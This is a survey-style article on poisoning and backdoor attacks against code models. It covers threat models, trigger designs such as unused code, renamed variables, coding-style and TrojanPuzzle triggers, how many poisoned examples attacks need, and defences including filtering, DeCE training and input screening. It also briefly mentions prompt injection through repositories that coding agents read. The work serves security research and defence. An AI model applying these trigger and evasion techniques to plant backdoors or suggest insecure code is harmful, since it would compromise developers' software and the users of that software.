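Outsiders can also add training data more easily when a model learns from code. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning attacks on predictive systems difficult to mount in the real world, because they require control over training. They do report real incidents, though, in which attackers poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay, tried to poison Gmail's spam filter and misled the malware service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from material that outsiders could submit, and public code repositories are likewise open to anyone.

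### One outsider, several threat models

Suppose an attacker publishes repositories, hoping a developer will train a code completion model on them. The attacker wants the model to suggest an outdated encryption setting to programmers at one company, and uses the company's standard file header as the trigger.

| Part | The outsider's position |
|---|---|
| Goal | Integrity; a particular output for a particular group of users |
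| Knowledge | The general task and the company's file header, but not the architecture, weights, filters or other training data |
| Access | Can add files to a public platform, but cannot edit other people's files or influence the training process |
| Constraints | The files must pass filters, look ordinary and form a small share of the data; the model must work normally for everyone else |
| Stage | Acts before training; the effect appears when programmers use the model |

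This is data poisoning. It resembles what the NIST scheme calls subpopulation poisoning, a form of targeted poisoning that affects every input that has a particular feature. Chen and colleagues would call it a backdoor.

If the outsider replaces the file header with an artificial name that nobody at the company would use, they also have to get that name into the company's code, perhaps by contributing to a project the company relies on. The attack then fits the NIST description of a backdoor, which requires control of both the training data and the later input.

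An outsider who writes a file used to train a completion model also controls the label, because the developer takes the correct continuation from the file itself. If the target is a defect detector, someone else may decide whether each function is flawed. The outsider is then limited to clean-label poisoning, which Vassilev and colleagues say typically needs more poisoned examples.

In model poisoning, an outsider trains and releases a model instead of publishing code. The outsider can poison any share of the training data, but has to persuade people to use the model. *Poison with Style* (2026) describes such an attacker, who fine-tunes an open model to write vulnerable code when the input follows a particular coding style. Many programmers use a tool that formats their code automatically, so the victim's own software can supply the trigger without the attacker changing the input.

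A coding agent could also open one of the same repositories during a task. Any instructions hidden there may then affect the agent immediately, without training. In this case the outsider has resource control, and the attack is prompt injection, which filtering the training data would not stop.

An outsider who acts only after training, by altering code that a detector will check, is making an adversarial example. If only the goal changes, the same planted files can serve as the "poisoning for good" described earlier. Yang and colleagues give it the same threat model as data poisoning.

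The attack in *Beware EviLLM* (2026) fits none of these categories well. The attacker interferes through the victim's ChatGPT account or browser, but doesn't control any training data and isn't the model's user. In this threat model, the provider is honest and the victim uses generated code with little review. The victim still receives vulnerable code, but part of the weakness lies in the account or browser, and Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms around a model to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies.

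### How realistic the assumptions are

Critics often say that researchers give their attackers access that real attackers would not have. The best evidence comes from Grosse and colleagues, who surveyed 271 people working with AI in industry between April and July 2023. They found that all six types of attack they considered were possible in some respondents' systems, but concluded that research is "often too generous with the attacker".

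Only 4.1% of respondents allowed outsiders both to inspect the model and to submit inputs, as a white-box attack requires, while 34.6% allowed the access needed for a black-box attack. Only 6.6% said their training data was publicly accessible. By contrast, 13 of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review, mostly on images, altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and the other three altered more.

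Most black-box attacks in another review needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of respondents named that range as their limit, but this figure understates the attacks' reach, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works wherever the limit is higher. About 24% of respondents reported higher limits. Cutting the requirement to 100 queries would raise this share only to about 29%. Most of the remaining systems allowed fewer than 100 queries or none, so a modest improvement in efficiency would not bring them within reach.

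The survey's results also apply imperfectly to code models. Grosse and colleagues asked about all kinds of AI and excluded people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Among respondents whose training data was closed to outsiders, nearly half took none of it from public sources, and about 17% took more than half of it from them. Developers of code models, who collect code from public platforms, are closer to the second group. That makes poisoning more plausible, but not at the rates used in many papers, because one outsider can write only a tiny fraction of the code on GitHub. White-box access is normal for a model with published weights but unrealistic for a closed commercial one. Nearly half of all respondents said they fine-tuned models from third parties, which gives some support to research on model poisoning.

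Defenders of strong assumptions reply that a worst-case test serves a different purpose. Vassilev and colleagues say that the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test systems and defences against the strongest opponents. The logic is simple. If $A$ is a set of weak attacks, $B$ is a larger set that includes them, and $s(a)$ is the success rate of attack $a$, then

$$\max_{a \in A} s(a) \leq \max_{a \in B} s(a)$$

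If a set of attacks $B$ contains another set $A$, a defence that holds against everything in $B$ also holds against everything in $A$. Past research, mainly on data other than code, supports testing defences against stronger attackers. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and co-workers later defeated 13 defences with adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of each defence. Tests against weaker attackers had made these defences look better than they were.

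However, this argument concerns the best attack in $B$, and an experiment tries only a few. Some defences resisted white-box attacks only because they hid the gradients those attacks followed, and better-designed attacks succeeded. A failed white-box attack is therefore good evidence for a defence only if the researchers seriously tried to adapt the attack to that defence.

The reply also doesn't justify claims about danger. An attack that succeeds with full access to the weights, or with 20% of the training data poisoned, shows that the model has a weakness, but not that an outsider could exploit it. To show that, researchers have to test the attack with only the access an outsider would have.

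Real attackers may not need sophisticated methods. Vassilev and colleagues report that Apruzzese and co-workers studied a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages and found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages about which the detector had been uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

Papers on defences can make equally generous assumptions about what the defender has. Yang and colleagues point out that defences against poisoning commonly assume access to the original clean dataset, but a developer who had that dataset could train on it instead.

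## Poisoned training data, poisoned models and their triggers

An attacker who publishes a few files can plant the same backdoor as one who runs an entire training process. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, define a backdoor as a pair of functions, $g$, which puts the trigger into an input, and $r$, which turns the correct output into the one the attacker wants. For a defect detector, $r$ could turn every verdict into "no defect". It can also keep part of the correct output. For example, a poisoned model that describes functions might first falsely state that a function is thread-safe, meaning that several parts of a program can safely run it at once, and then describe it accurately.

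A developer who trains on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples is solving the following problem, usually without knowing it:

$$\min_{\theta}\ (1-\varepsilon)\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),\,y)\right]}_{\text{clean loss}}\;+\;\varepsilon\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\left[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(g(x)),\,r(y))\right]}_{\text{triggered loss}}$$

$D$ is the clean data, $S$ is the set of ordinary examples the attacker used to make the poisoned ones, and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning rate. The clean loss measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct ones on ordinary code. The triggered loss measures how far they are from the attacker's outputs on code that contains the trigger. The developer only minimises the average loss over the whole dataset, but because the dataset mixes clean and poisoned examples, that average is a sum of the two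 losses, each weighted by its share of the data.

One might expect the attack to fail once $\varepsilon$ is small enough, but it need not. If the trigger never occurs in clean data, the model can learn the attacker's output for triggered code without getting anything else wrong, so the two losses don't compete. A model that makes both as small as possible also minimises their weighted sum, for any $\varepsilon$ above zero. A low poisoning rate then means only that training meets the poisoned examples less often. (Real training stops short of a perfect minimum, so a rate can still be too low in practice.)

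The losses conflict if the trigger is common in clean code, because the same pattern then usually comes with correct outputs. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) used naming habits as triggers in a defect detector. When a habit already appeared in 60% of the clean examples, the attack succeeded less than half the time on average.

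### What the attacker controls

In data poisoning, the attacker chooses $g$, $r$ and the poisoned examples. The developer chooses the model, the rest of the data and the length of training, which also strongly affect $\varepsilon$. The attacker cannot test the poisoned examples on the victim's model beforehand.

In model poisoning, the attacker can give any weight to the loss on triggered inputs, train until this loss and the loss on clean inputs are both low, test the model, and retrain if the results are poor. If the attacker edits the model's weights directly, there may be no poisoned examples to find.

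An attacker who controls pre-training can affect several tasks through one model. In 2023, Li and co-workers planted backdoors during the pre-training of CodeT5 and PLBART, two models that read and write code. They aimed to affect whatever task a user later fine-tuned the model for, including defect detection, clone detection and translation. According to Hussain and colleagues, the other nine attacks in their 2024 review were all introduced during fine-tuning, where experiments take much less computation because researchers can start from a published model.

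Most of the experiments below assume that attackers poison training data through public code. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out that attackers can buy stars and activity for their repositories, which makes developers more likely to collect them.

### From unused code to coding style

Hussain and colleagues describe triggers under six headings. Researchers have experimented most with one of these, whether the trigger stays the same from example to example.

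Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi used as their trigger a statement that never runs because it sits behind a condition that never holds. In one version of the attack, they added the same statement to every poisoned function. In another, they used a random grammar to generate a different statement each time. They attacked two models that predict a function's name from its body: one that reads code as a sequence of tokens and another, code2seq, that reads its syntax tree. To the researchers' surprise, the varied statements worked almost as well as the fixed one, and Yang, Xu and colleagues put the success rate of both close to 100%. The models can evidently learn a whole family of statements as a trigger, rather than only an exact string.

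Removing unused code before training is a possible defence, but such code can be hard to identify. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi found that a widely used compiler, even at its highest optimisation level, did not detect that a simple trigonometric condition can never be true.

In 2022, Wan and co-workers attacked code search by adding unused code to functions. These functions rose in the ranking when the user's query included a common word such as "file". BadCode, published by Sun and co-workers in 2023, changes a variable or function name instead of adding a statement. According to Ye and colleagues, changing a single name was enough to lift vulnerable code into the top 11% of results.

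Wan and colleagues' attack and BadCode are hard to classify because each needs both a certain word in the query and a certain pattern in the code. Hussain and colleagues count both parts as the trigger for Wan and colleagues' attack, but only the query word for BadCode. Ye and colleagues describe BadCode's trigger as the name in the code. Defenders need to know the code pattern to find poisoned functions in a dataset, and the query word to work out which users are at risk.

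Using the same trigger name in every poisoned example leaves a statistical trace. AFRAIDOOR, the attack by Yang, Xu and colleagues, therefore renames variables differently in each example. The attacker trains a small model on clean data, then searches for names that make this model more likely to produce the attacker's chosen output. The names can differ because they all favour the same output. Adversarial examples are made in the same way, but here the results go into a training set. The small model was a simple two-layer network, yet the poisoned examples made with it also worked on CodeBERT, CodeT5 and PLBART.

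Without a defence, the AFRAIDOOR attack succeeded almost every time at both name prediction and summarisation. Spectral signatures, a common detection method that looks for outliers in a model's internal representation of the data, found 1.4% of its triggers in summarisation and 30% in name prediction. The same method found 95% and 89% of triggers made of fixed unused code. Three people who searched for poisoned examples by hand found about 4% of AFRAIDOOR's, but at least 89% of those with unused code.

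Ye and colleagues use triggers that replace a common way of writing something with a rare equivalent, such as a different form of loop, rather than adding code. They catalogued 25 such patterns, measured how often each occurs in The Stack, a very large collection of public code, and set 10% as the limit for calling a pattern rare. The drop in loss on triggered examples over the first few passes through the data correlated strongly with the final success rate, at 0.84 for clone detection and 0.79 for defect detection.

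Combining patterns made attacks more successful when little of the data was poisoned. With 1% poisoned, attacks using rare ways of increasing a counter succeeded 9% of the time on average, and those using a rare form of loop succeeded 32% of the time. Attacks combining the two succeeded 66% of the time.

The same researchers ran the older types of attack under the same conditions, so the triggers can be compared directly. In the table, success rates are for defect detection with CodeBERT at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The detector columns give the average share of poisoned examples that four automatic methods found at a 10% poisoning rate. The readers were two groups of ten people with computer science backgrounds, one briefed on backdoors in image models and the other on backdoors in text models.

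| Trigger | Success at 1%, 5%, 10% | Detectors, CodeT5 | Detectors, StarCoder | Readers, by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused code | 99.8%, 99.7%, 99.7% | 52% | 62% | 92%, 100% |
| Altered names | 99.7%, 100%, 100% | 64% | 54% | 50%, 67% |
| AFRAIDOOR | 88.4%, 100%, 100% | 66% | 58% | 58%, 75% |
| Rare coding style | 70.5%, 93.2%, 95.5% | 18% | 21% | 42%, 50% |

Style triggers were the hardest to find, but they needed more poisoned data to work well. AFRAIDOOR looks much less stealthy here than in its original tests. Spectral signatures alone found 82% of its examples with CodeT5 and 44% with the 3-billion-parameter StarCoder, and readers noticed it more often than they noticed plain altered names. The two teams used different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

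The readers' results rest on very few examples. Ye and colleagues write that they poisoned a quarter of the 50 examples for each trigger, but also that they poisoned ten. All the shares in the readers' column are multiples of one twelfth, which would fit 12 poisoned examples. If so, each example accounts for about eight percentage points, which is the whole difference between altered names and coding style in one of the groups.

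Defect detection is also a weak test. CodeBERT was right only 63.6% of the time before poisoning, and always giving the more common answer would have been right 54% of the time. Ye and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the model gives the attacker's output, even if it would have done so anyway. Several style patterns had success rates of 25% to 30% on this task even though the model had hardly learned them. In clone detection, where CodeBERT is far more accurate, patterns that the model failed to learn had success rates of about 2% or less. Much of a low success rate on defect detection may therefore come from the model's ordinary mistakes.

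### Poisoned code completion

With completion models, the attacker has to make the model write something specific. In 2021, Schuster and co-workers got two models, one of them GPT-2, to suggest a weak encryption mode or an insecure connection protocol. Hussain and colleagues give an example of a trigger combining a copyright line that names a company with the code just before the suggestion.

Some poisoning attacks put the insecure code itself into the training files, where a filter that knows what to look for can find it. In TrojanPuzzle (2023), Aghakhani and co-workers left out the word that would identify the code as insecure. They made many versions of each poisoned example. Each version has a different random word in one place in the trigger and repeats that word in the output. The model, CodeGen-Multi, learned to copy whatever word is in that place. If a programmer's input later has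 the missing word there, the model copies it and completes the insecure line. Hussain and colleagues report that the attack withstood filters that search for known signatures. Its weakness is that it works only if the missing word appears in the right place in the programmer's input.

Either attack causes harm only if a developer accepts the insecure suggestion. Oh and co-workers tested this in 2024 with 30 professional developers, who each worked on three programming tasks. Those who used a poisoned chat assistant put insecure code into their programs more often than those who used a completion tool or no tool. In the researchers' separate survey of 238 developers and students, people tended to overlook the risk of poisoning. Thirty people are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely, but the difference between tools matters. A poisoning attack's success rate measures how often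 the model suggests insecure code, and how much of that code ends up in software depends on how people work with the assistant.

### How much poison an attack needs

Some papers on code models exceed the 5% limit on the share of training data that is poisoned. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi cite image studies that used 5%, 10% and up to 20% as examples of a small fraction. Ye and colleagues included a 1% poisoning rate in their main experiments, but tested other models and most of the other programming languages only at 10%.

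Whether a rate is realistic depends on the size of the dataset. The training part of Devign has 21,854 functions, so a rate of 5% means

$$0.05 \times 21{,}854 \approx 1{,}093 \text{ functions.}$$

For pre-training, the largest model that Souly and colleagues built is a convenient example. It learned from 260 billion tokens, and the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. The same rate then means

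$$\frac{0.05 \times 260{,}000{,}000{,}000}{1{,}680} \approx 7.7 \text{ million documents.}$$

The next table adds the Python part of CodeSearchNet, a dataset of functions and their descriptions that researchers use for code search and summarisation.

| Training set | Poisoned items at 0.1% | At 1% | At 5% | 250 items as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign, 21,854 functions | 22 | 219 | 1,093 | 1.1% |
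| CodeSearchNet Python, 251,820 functions | 252 | 2,518 | 12,591 | 0.1% |
| Pre-training text, 260 billion tokens | 155,000 | 1.5 million | 7.7 million | 0.00016% |

One person could easily publish a thousand functions but would struggle to get them into Devign, whose functions all come from two established projects, FFmpeg and Qemu, and were labelled by hand. Pre-training data is much more open, but an attacker could poison only a small share of it. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate at most 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical pre-training dataset. If an attack's success depended on the share of poisoned data, large models would be fairly safe from outsiders.

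The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs does not appear to grow with the amount of clean training data. In one study, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work on every model, even though the largest model saw over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers trained 72 models in all, including some small ones on half or double the usual amount of data, and the attack's success still depended on the number of poisoned documents.

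They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how often a given number of poisoned examples succeeded. GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved the same way when they trained it through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

This fits the backdoor objective, in which a small $\varepsilon$ makes poisoned examples rarer, but the model can still lower its loss by learning from them. Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack's success depends on how many successive weight updates include poisoned data. When they put many poisoned examples in the same update, the attack needed more of them in total.

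None of these backdoors involved code, so the numbers may not apply to code models. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The researchers did not test whether their pre-training backdoors would survive the full process that turns a raw model into an assistant.

Research on code models only hints at whether an attack's success depends on the poisoning rate or the number of poisoned examples. At a rate of 1%, Ye and colleagues poisoned about 94 examples for code translation, 219 for defect detection and 467 for code repair. Their style triggers succeeded in 78%, 70% and 98% of cases, respectively. Results therefore varied widely at the same rate, but the task also affected them, since the attack succeeded more often on translation than on defect detection with fewer than half as many poisoned examples. Separating the effects of rate and number would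 require adding clean code while keeping the task and the number of poisoned files fixed. Until then, it would help if papers on code models reported the number of poisoned examples alongside the rate.

### Triggers that nobody planted

All the triggers described so far work because someone prepared the model to respond to them. In *PELICAN*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2023) searched for triggers that work without this preparation. They tested the search on 15 models that analyse compiled programs, and three instructions were enough for a success rate of 86%. They also used such triggers against two closed-source commercial tools.

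One of the models, StateFormer, infers a function's inputs from its compiled code. Zhang and colleagues found a combination of instruction fragments that changed its prediction for over 90% of functions. In their example, the model predicted an input that didn't exist. They think it had learned to associate certain low-level patterns with that kind of input, regardless of what the function does. The fragments did not form valid instructions, so the researchers searched a dictionary of about 120,000 real instructions for usable triggers.

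In terms of the backdoor objective, an attacker who plants a backdoor fixes $g$ and lets training adjust $\theta$. Here $\theta$ is already fixed, and the attacker looks for a $g$ that suits it:

$$\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(g(x)),\,y_{\text{target}})\right]$$

A trigger of this kind takes one search to find and then works on many inputs, as a planted trigger does, whereas an ordinary adversarial example requires a new search for every input $x$.

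This weakness is a backdoor under the formal definitions, which don't specify how it got into the model. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi require only a pair $(g, r)$ that has a high chance of producing the attacker's output. Hussain and colleagues introduce trojans as something a malicious actor inserts during training, but their formal definition requires only that the model give an output of the attacker's choosing when a trigger is present.

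Zhang and colleagues admit that their "natural backdoors" resemble universal adversarial perturbations, a term from image research for a single small change that makes a model misclassify many pictures. They chose the word "backdoor" partly to raise more alarm. Such weaknesses also occur outside compiled code. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) used 20 types of planted backdoor as a guide and found natural counterparts for most of them.

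In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue for a sharper distinction, in which a universal perturbation can be an arbitrary pattern that happens to exploit a model's sensitivity, while a natural trigger reflects a real correlation in the training data. For example, if a variable name mostly occurs in functions whose descriptions mention files, a search model may rely on the name instead of the rest of the code.

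Each trigger examined for code search and summarisation contained at least one word that the training data linked unusually strongly to the target output, and removing that word weakened the trigger far more than removing others. Changing the training procedure made little difference. In defect detection, the attack's success rate stayed around 40% across changes to seven settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

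Other results fit their view less well. The researchers found the triggers by the same kind of search that produces adversarial examples. Some of the resulting names are unlike anything a programmer would write, and the researchers had to count the names' parts separately to show that they could arise naturally. The words with the strongest links to the target worked only slightly better on their own than random ones. Biased data seems to account for only part of these triggers' effect, and the search for the rest.

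Natural triggers are also mostly weaker than planted ones. In defect detection, planted triggers succeeded nearly every time. The best natural ones made CodeBERT miss a defect in 57% of cases, CodeT5 in 10%, and UniXcoder, another small code model, in 74%. These figures count only verdicts that the trigger changed. Summarisation and repair were harder to attack, with average success rates of about 6% for CodeBERT. Chen and colleagues prepared three triggers on a small imitation of GPT-3.5, and one of them worked on the real model, in 12% of cases.

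A working trigger in a downloaded model isn't enough to show that someone poisoned it, because clean models can have triggers too. A success rate near 100% would be suspicious, but weaker triggers are ambiguous. With 1% of the data poisoned, Ye and colleagues' style triggers did slightly worse on defect detection than the natural triggers in a clean UniXcoder.

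## Defences against poisoning, by the stage at which they act

A developer who suspects poisoned training data can search the data before training, change the training so that the model doesn't learn the trigger, or apply a defence to the finished model. The choice depends on what the developer can access. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger usually can't see its training data, so only the last option remains.

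| Stage | What the defender does | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Finds and deletes poisoned examples | The training data, plus either some clean code or a trial model trained on the suspect data |
| During training | Makes the model learn the task but not the trigger | Control of the training |
| After training: repair | Searches for the trigger and retrains the model to ignore it | The weights and a small clean dataset |
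| After training: screening | Removes the trigger from each input or limits its influence | Queries to the model; some methods also need its scores |

### Filtering the data before training

Spectral signatures, which Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi adapted from image research to code, require a model that already has the backdoor. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and records its internal representation of each example, a long list of numbers $h_i$. If the model has learned a trigger, it tends to represent poisoned examples differently from the rest, which stretches the cloud of points in one direction. The defender finds the direction $v$ in which the points vary most and gives each example a score:

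$$s_i = \left((h_i - \bar{h})\cdot v\right)^2$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average representation. The defender deletes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

This method's results vary widely, even when the trigger is fixed unused code. Yang, Xu and colleagues found up to 95% of examples poisoned this way, while Ye and colleagues found 44% with CodeT5 and 23% with StarCoder. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, found 11% in defect detection and 3% in clone detection. The studies used different tasks, models and amounts of poison. Ye and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data and Sun and colleagues 1%, and a smaller group of poisoned examples stretches the cloud less.

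CodeDetector, by Li and co-workers, looks for trigger words instead of unusual examples. The defender again trains a model on the suspect data, then lists the most influential words using integrated gradients, a technique that estimates how much each word of an input contributed to the output. The defender inserts these words into clean test code. If a word lowers the model's performance score by more than 0.3, the defender treats it as a trigger and deletes every training example that contains it.

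This fails when the trigger is a whole statement. Sun and colleagues found in a clone detection test that the full statement reduced the model's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) to almost zero, but no single word from it lowered the score by more than 0.01. They rebuilt CodeDetector from its published description because its code isn't public.

A filter can make an attack stronger if it deletes clean examples instead of poisoned ones. In *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried a filter called BKI, which also ranks words by their importance to a trained model. In one code generation test with CodeBERT, the attack success rate rose from 57% to 94% after filtering. They suggest that BKI had deleted clean examples and so increased the share of poisoned ones.

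KillBadCode, Sun and colleagues' own method, doesn't require a backdoored model. It relies on the repetitiveness of ordinary code. Even a simple statistical model can predict much of what programmers write, but it predicts most triggers badly. The method has four steps:

1. The defender trains a 4-gram model, which predicts each token from the three before it, on about 2,000 clean snippets. This takes seconds.
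2. For every snippet in the suspect data, the defender measures the model's cross-entropy, which is higher the worse the model predicts the snippet. The defender then deletes one token at a time and measures again.
3. Whenever a deletion lowers the cross-entropy, the defender credits the drop to the deleted token, and adds up each token's drops over the whole dataset.
4. The defender treats the ten tokens with the highest totals as triggers and deletes every example that contains one of them.

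If $H(c)$ is the cross-entropy of snippet $c$, and $c_{-i}$ is the snippet without its $i$-th token, the total for a token $t$ is

$$\Delta(t) = \sum_{c}\ \sum_{i:\,c_i = t} \max\left(0,\ H(c) - H(c_{-i})\right)$$

Adding up each token's scores across the dataset matters because harmless tokens can look odd in a single snippet. In one example, the harmless token `hex` looked odder than the trigger, but the trigger had the higher total. ONION, an earlier method for ordinary text, judges each text separately. When Sun and colleagues adapted it to code, it wrongly flagged between 34% and 86% of clean examples.

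Stronger language models did worse than the 4-gram model. In a defect detection test, the 4-gram model found every poisoned example in 20 minutes and flagged 3.8% of the clean examples. CodeLlama also found every poisoned example, but it took 21 hours and flagged 93% of the clean ones. Sun and colleagues explain that a large model predicts from the whole snippet, so one strange token hardly affects its overall score.

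KillBadCode was tested against five poisoning attacks on each of four tasks (defect detection, clone detection, code search and code repair), with 1% of the training examples poisoned. Its recall was 100% in all 20 cases. The reported average false positive rate is 8.30%, but the 20 listed rates average 6.8% and range from 0.5% to 23%.

Filtering reduced clean accuracy only slightly. In defect detection, CodeBERT's accuracy was 61.7% with filtering, compared with 61.9% without it and 63.5% for a model trained on clean data. The attack success rate fell from 99% to 34%, close to the clean model's 31%, which comes from ordinary mistakes that count as successful attacks. In clone detection, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 4%.

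One result in code repair is hard to reconcile with perfect recall. The attacks aimed to make the model write a fixed malicious program, which the clean model never wrote. In one of the five attacks, a model trained on the filtered data still wrote this program for 15% of the inputs with triggers. It could hardly have learned to do so if the filter had removed every poisoned example.

KillBadCode's recall also depends on how the defender splits code into tokens. When Sun and colleagues used CodeBERT's tokeniser instead of CodeLlama's, average recall in defect detection fell from 100% to 8%. The method doesn't look for triggers in comments, and because it always picks ten tokens, it would delete examples even from an unpoisoned dataset.

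### Why most flagged examples are clean

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned, and a filter has 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate. The filter correctly flags 900 of the 1,000 poisoned examples, but it also flags 9,900 of the 99,000 clean ones. Only about 8% of the flagged examples are poisoned. Researchers call this share precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\varepsilon}{r\varepsilon + f(1-\varepsilon)}$$

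where $r$ is the recall, $f$ the false positive rate and $\varepsilon$ the poisoning rate. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the same filter's precision would be below 1%. To reach a precision of one half at a 1% poisoning rate, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.9%.

Sun and colleagues report precision of 78% to 100% for KillBadCode, which doesn't fit a 1% poisoning rate. In the test with a false positive rate of 3.8%, even perfect recall would give a precision of only 21% at that poisoning rate. They report 96%, which is about right if half the examples are poisoned. At their average false positive rate of 8.3%, perfect recall with 1% poisoning would give a precision of about 11%.

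Low precision matters little if the defender deletes flagged examples automatically and has plenty of data, as the small losses in accuracy show. It matters more if people review the flagged files. In the example above, reviewers would read twelve files for every poisoned one they found, and a flag would be weak evidence against whoever wrote the file.

Sun and colleagues suggest a second check. The defender trains a model on the filtered data, uses it to predict labels for the flagged examples, and deletes only those whose given label differs from the prediction. This reduced false positives on all four tasks, but it takes longer and depends on an accurate model. The predictions of a defect detector with 62% accuracy will differ from many correct labels.

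The poisoned examples that a filter misses can do more damage than the clean ones it deletes. In the example, the filter misses 100, which make up about 0.1% of the filtered data. Yang, Zhou and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a code repair dataset, or about 47 examples, with unused code as the trigger. CodeT5 then produced the attacker's output for 91% of inputs with the trigger. GraphCodeBERT, another small code model, did so for only 21%, so the danger from a few missed examples depends heavily on the model.

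### Training that resists the trigger

Yang, Zhou and colleagues' own defence, deceptive cross-entropy (DeCE), leaves the poisoned examples in the data and changes the loss function. They observed that code models learn the main task first and the trigger later. In one experiment, the attack success rate jumped to nearly 90% by the third pass through the data.

They blame the standard loss, cross-entropy. For each token in a training example, it equals $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. A model that has learned the main task gives the attacker's tokens a probability near zero, so their loss is very large. The model can then lower its average loss considerably by learning a few poisoned examples.

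DeCE makes two changes. It first smooths the label, so that the correct token counts for slightly less than certainty and the remainder is spread over the vocabulary. It then mixes this smoothed label $y'$ into the model's prediction before comparing the two:

$$p' = \alpha^{e}\,p + (1-\alpha^{e})\,y', \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DeCE}} = -\sum_{i} y'_i \log p'_i$$

Here $e$ is the number of the current pass through the data, $\alpha$ is slightly below 1 (0.99 by default), and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Because the mixed prediction already contains part of the answer, it can't be completely wrong, so the loss can't grow without limit.

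The formula also shows how much DeCE reduces the influence of each training token. Ignoring the smoothing, it multiplies the correction that standard cross-entropy would make to the token's score by

$$w = \frac{\alpha^{e}p}{\alpha^{e}p + 1 - \alpha^{e}}$$

| Probability the model gives the token | Weight in pass 1 | Weight in pass 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 69% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 4% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 0.04% |

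Under DeCE, tokens to which the model gives a very low probability have almost no influence on training. These include the attacker's tokens but also correct code that is rare, so DeCE might make it harder for a model to learn an unusual library call.

In the main experiments, Yang, Zhou and colleagues trained five models with 125 to 350 million parameters to write Python and Java containing database queries and to repair Java code. They poisoned 5% of the code-writing data and 1% of the repair data. Attacks often succeeded more than 90% of the time without a defence, but the success rate never exceeded 0.05% with DeCE.

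The DeCE experiments measured clean performance mainly by BLEU, which compares the wording of the output with a reference answer and doesn't test whether the code works. CodeT5+ scored 76.1 on the Python task after training on clean data and 75.5 after training on poisoned data with DeCE. GraphCodeBERT's score on the Java task fell much more under one attack, from 57.5 with clean data to 47.9 with poisoned data and DeCE, although the poison alone had lowered it to 49.6. Another defence, moderate-fitting, limits how closely a model fits its training data. It stopped one attack on CodeBERT completely but reduced the model's BLEU score from 56 to 34.

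### Repairing a model or screening its inputs

With EliBadCode, a defender tries to recover the trigger from a finished model and then train the model to ignore it. This requires the model's weights and a small clean dataset. According to Chen and colleagues' 2026 study of natural backdoors, the defender first narrows the vocabulary to words that programmers could use in names. For each possible output, such as "no defect", the defender then searches for a short string of these words that pushes clean examples towards that output. If one output is much easier to reach than the others, it is probably the attacker's target.

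The defender trims the trigger string to the words that affect the model's output and inserts them into clean code, with labels that contradict the attacker's target. A short round of fine-tuning on these examples, called unlearning, breaks the link between the trigger and the output.

A defender who can only query the model can screen its inputs instead. *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code* (2023) introduced OSEQL, which removes lines from an input and looks for outliers among the model's outputs. Suppose an attacker adds a line of unused code to the flawed function `average`, and a backdoored defect detector classifies the function as sound. The defender submits copies of the function, each with a different line removed. If only the copy without the unused line is classified as defective, that line is probably the trigger.

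The example also suggests two weaknesses. A trigger that appears on several lines, such as a renamed variable, would survive the removal of any one line. The defence could also raise false alarms. If a sound version of `average` had a line checking for an empty list, removing that line would create a real defect. The model would be right to change its verdict, but the change would make the check look like a trigger.

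CodePurify checks the input and cleans it. It looks for the trigger using entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model's prediction is. A masked language model, which fills gaps in text, then replaces the suspicious part with something more ordinary.

Screening can also happen while a model is writing. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) protects models that write Verilog, a language for designing chips. Malicious circuitry is especially harmful because nobody can patch a chip after manufacture. The method assumes that attackers will usually put triggers in parts of a request that don't affect what the circuit does, such as a demand for clean code. Changing a functional part, such as the number of bits, would make the circuit more likely to fail its tests.

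A small model with 0.6 billion parameters first reduces the request to its functional part. At each step, the code model then scores every possible next token twice, once using the full request ($\ell_{\text{full}}$) and once using the reduced one ($\ell_{\text{key}}$). The method combines the two sets of scores:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{key}} + e^{-\beta D}\left(\ell_{\text{full}} - \ell_{\text{key}}\right)$$

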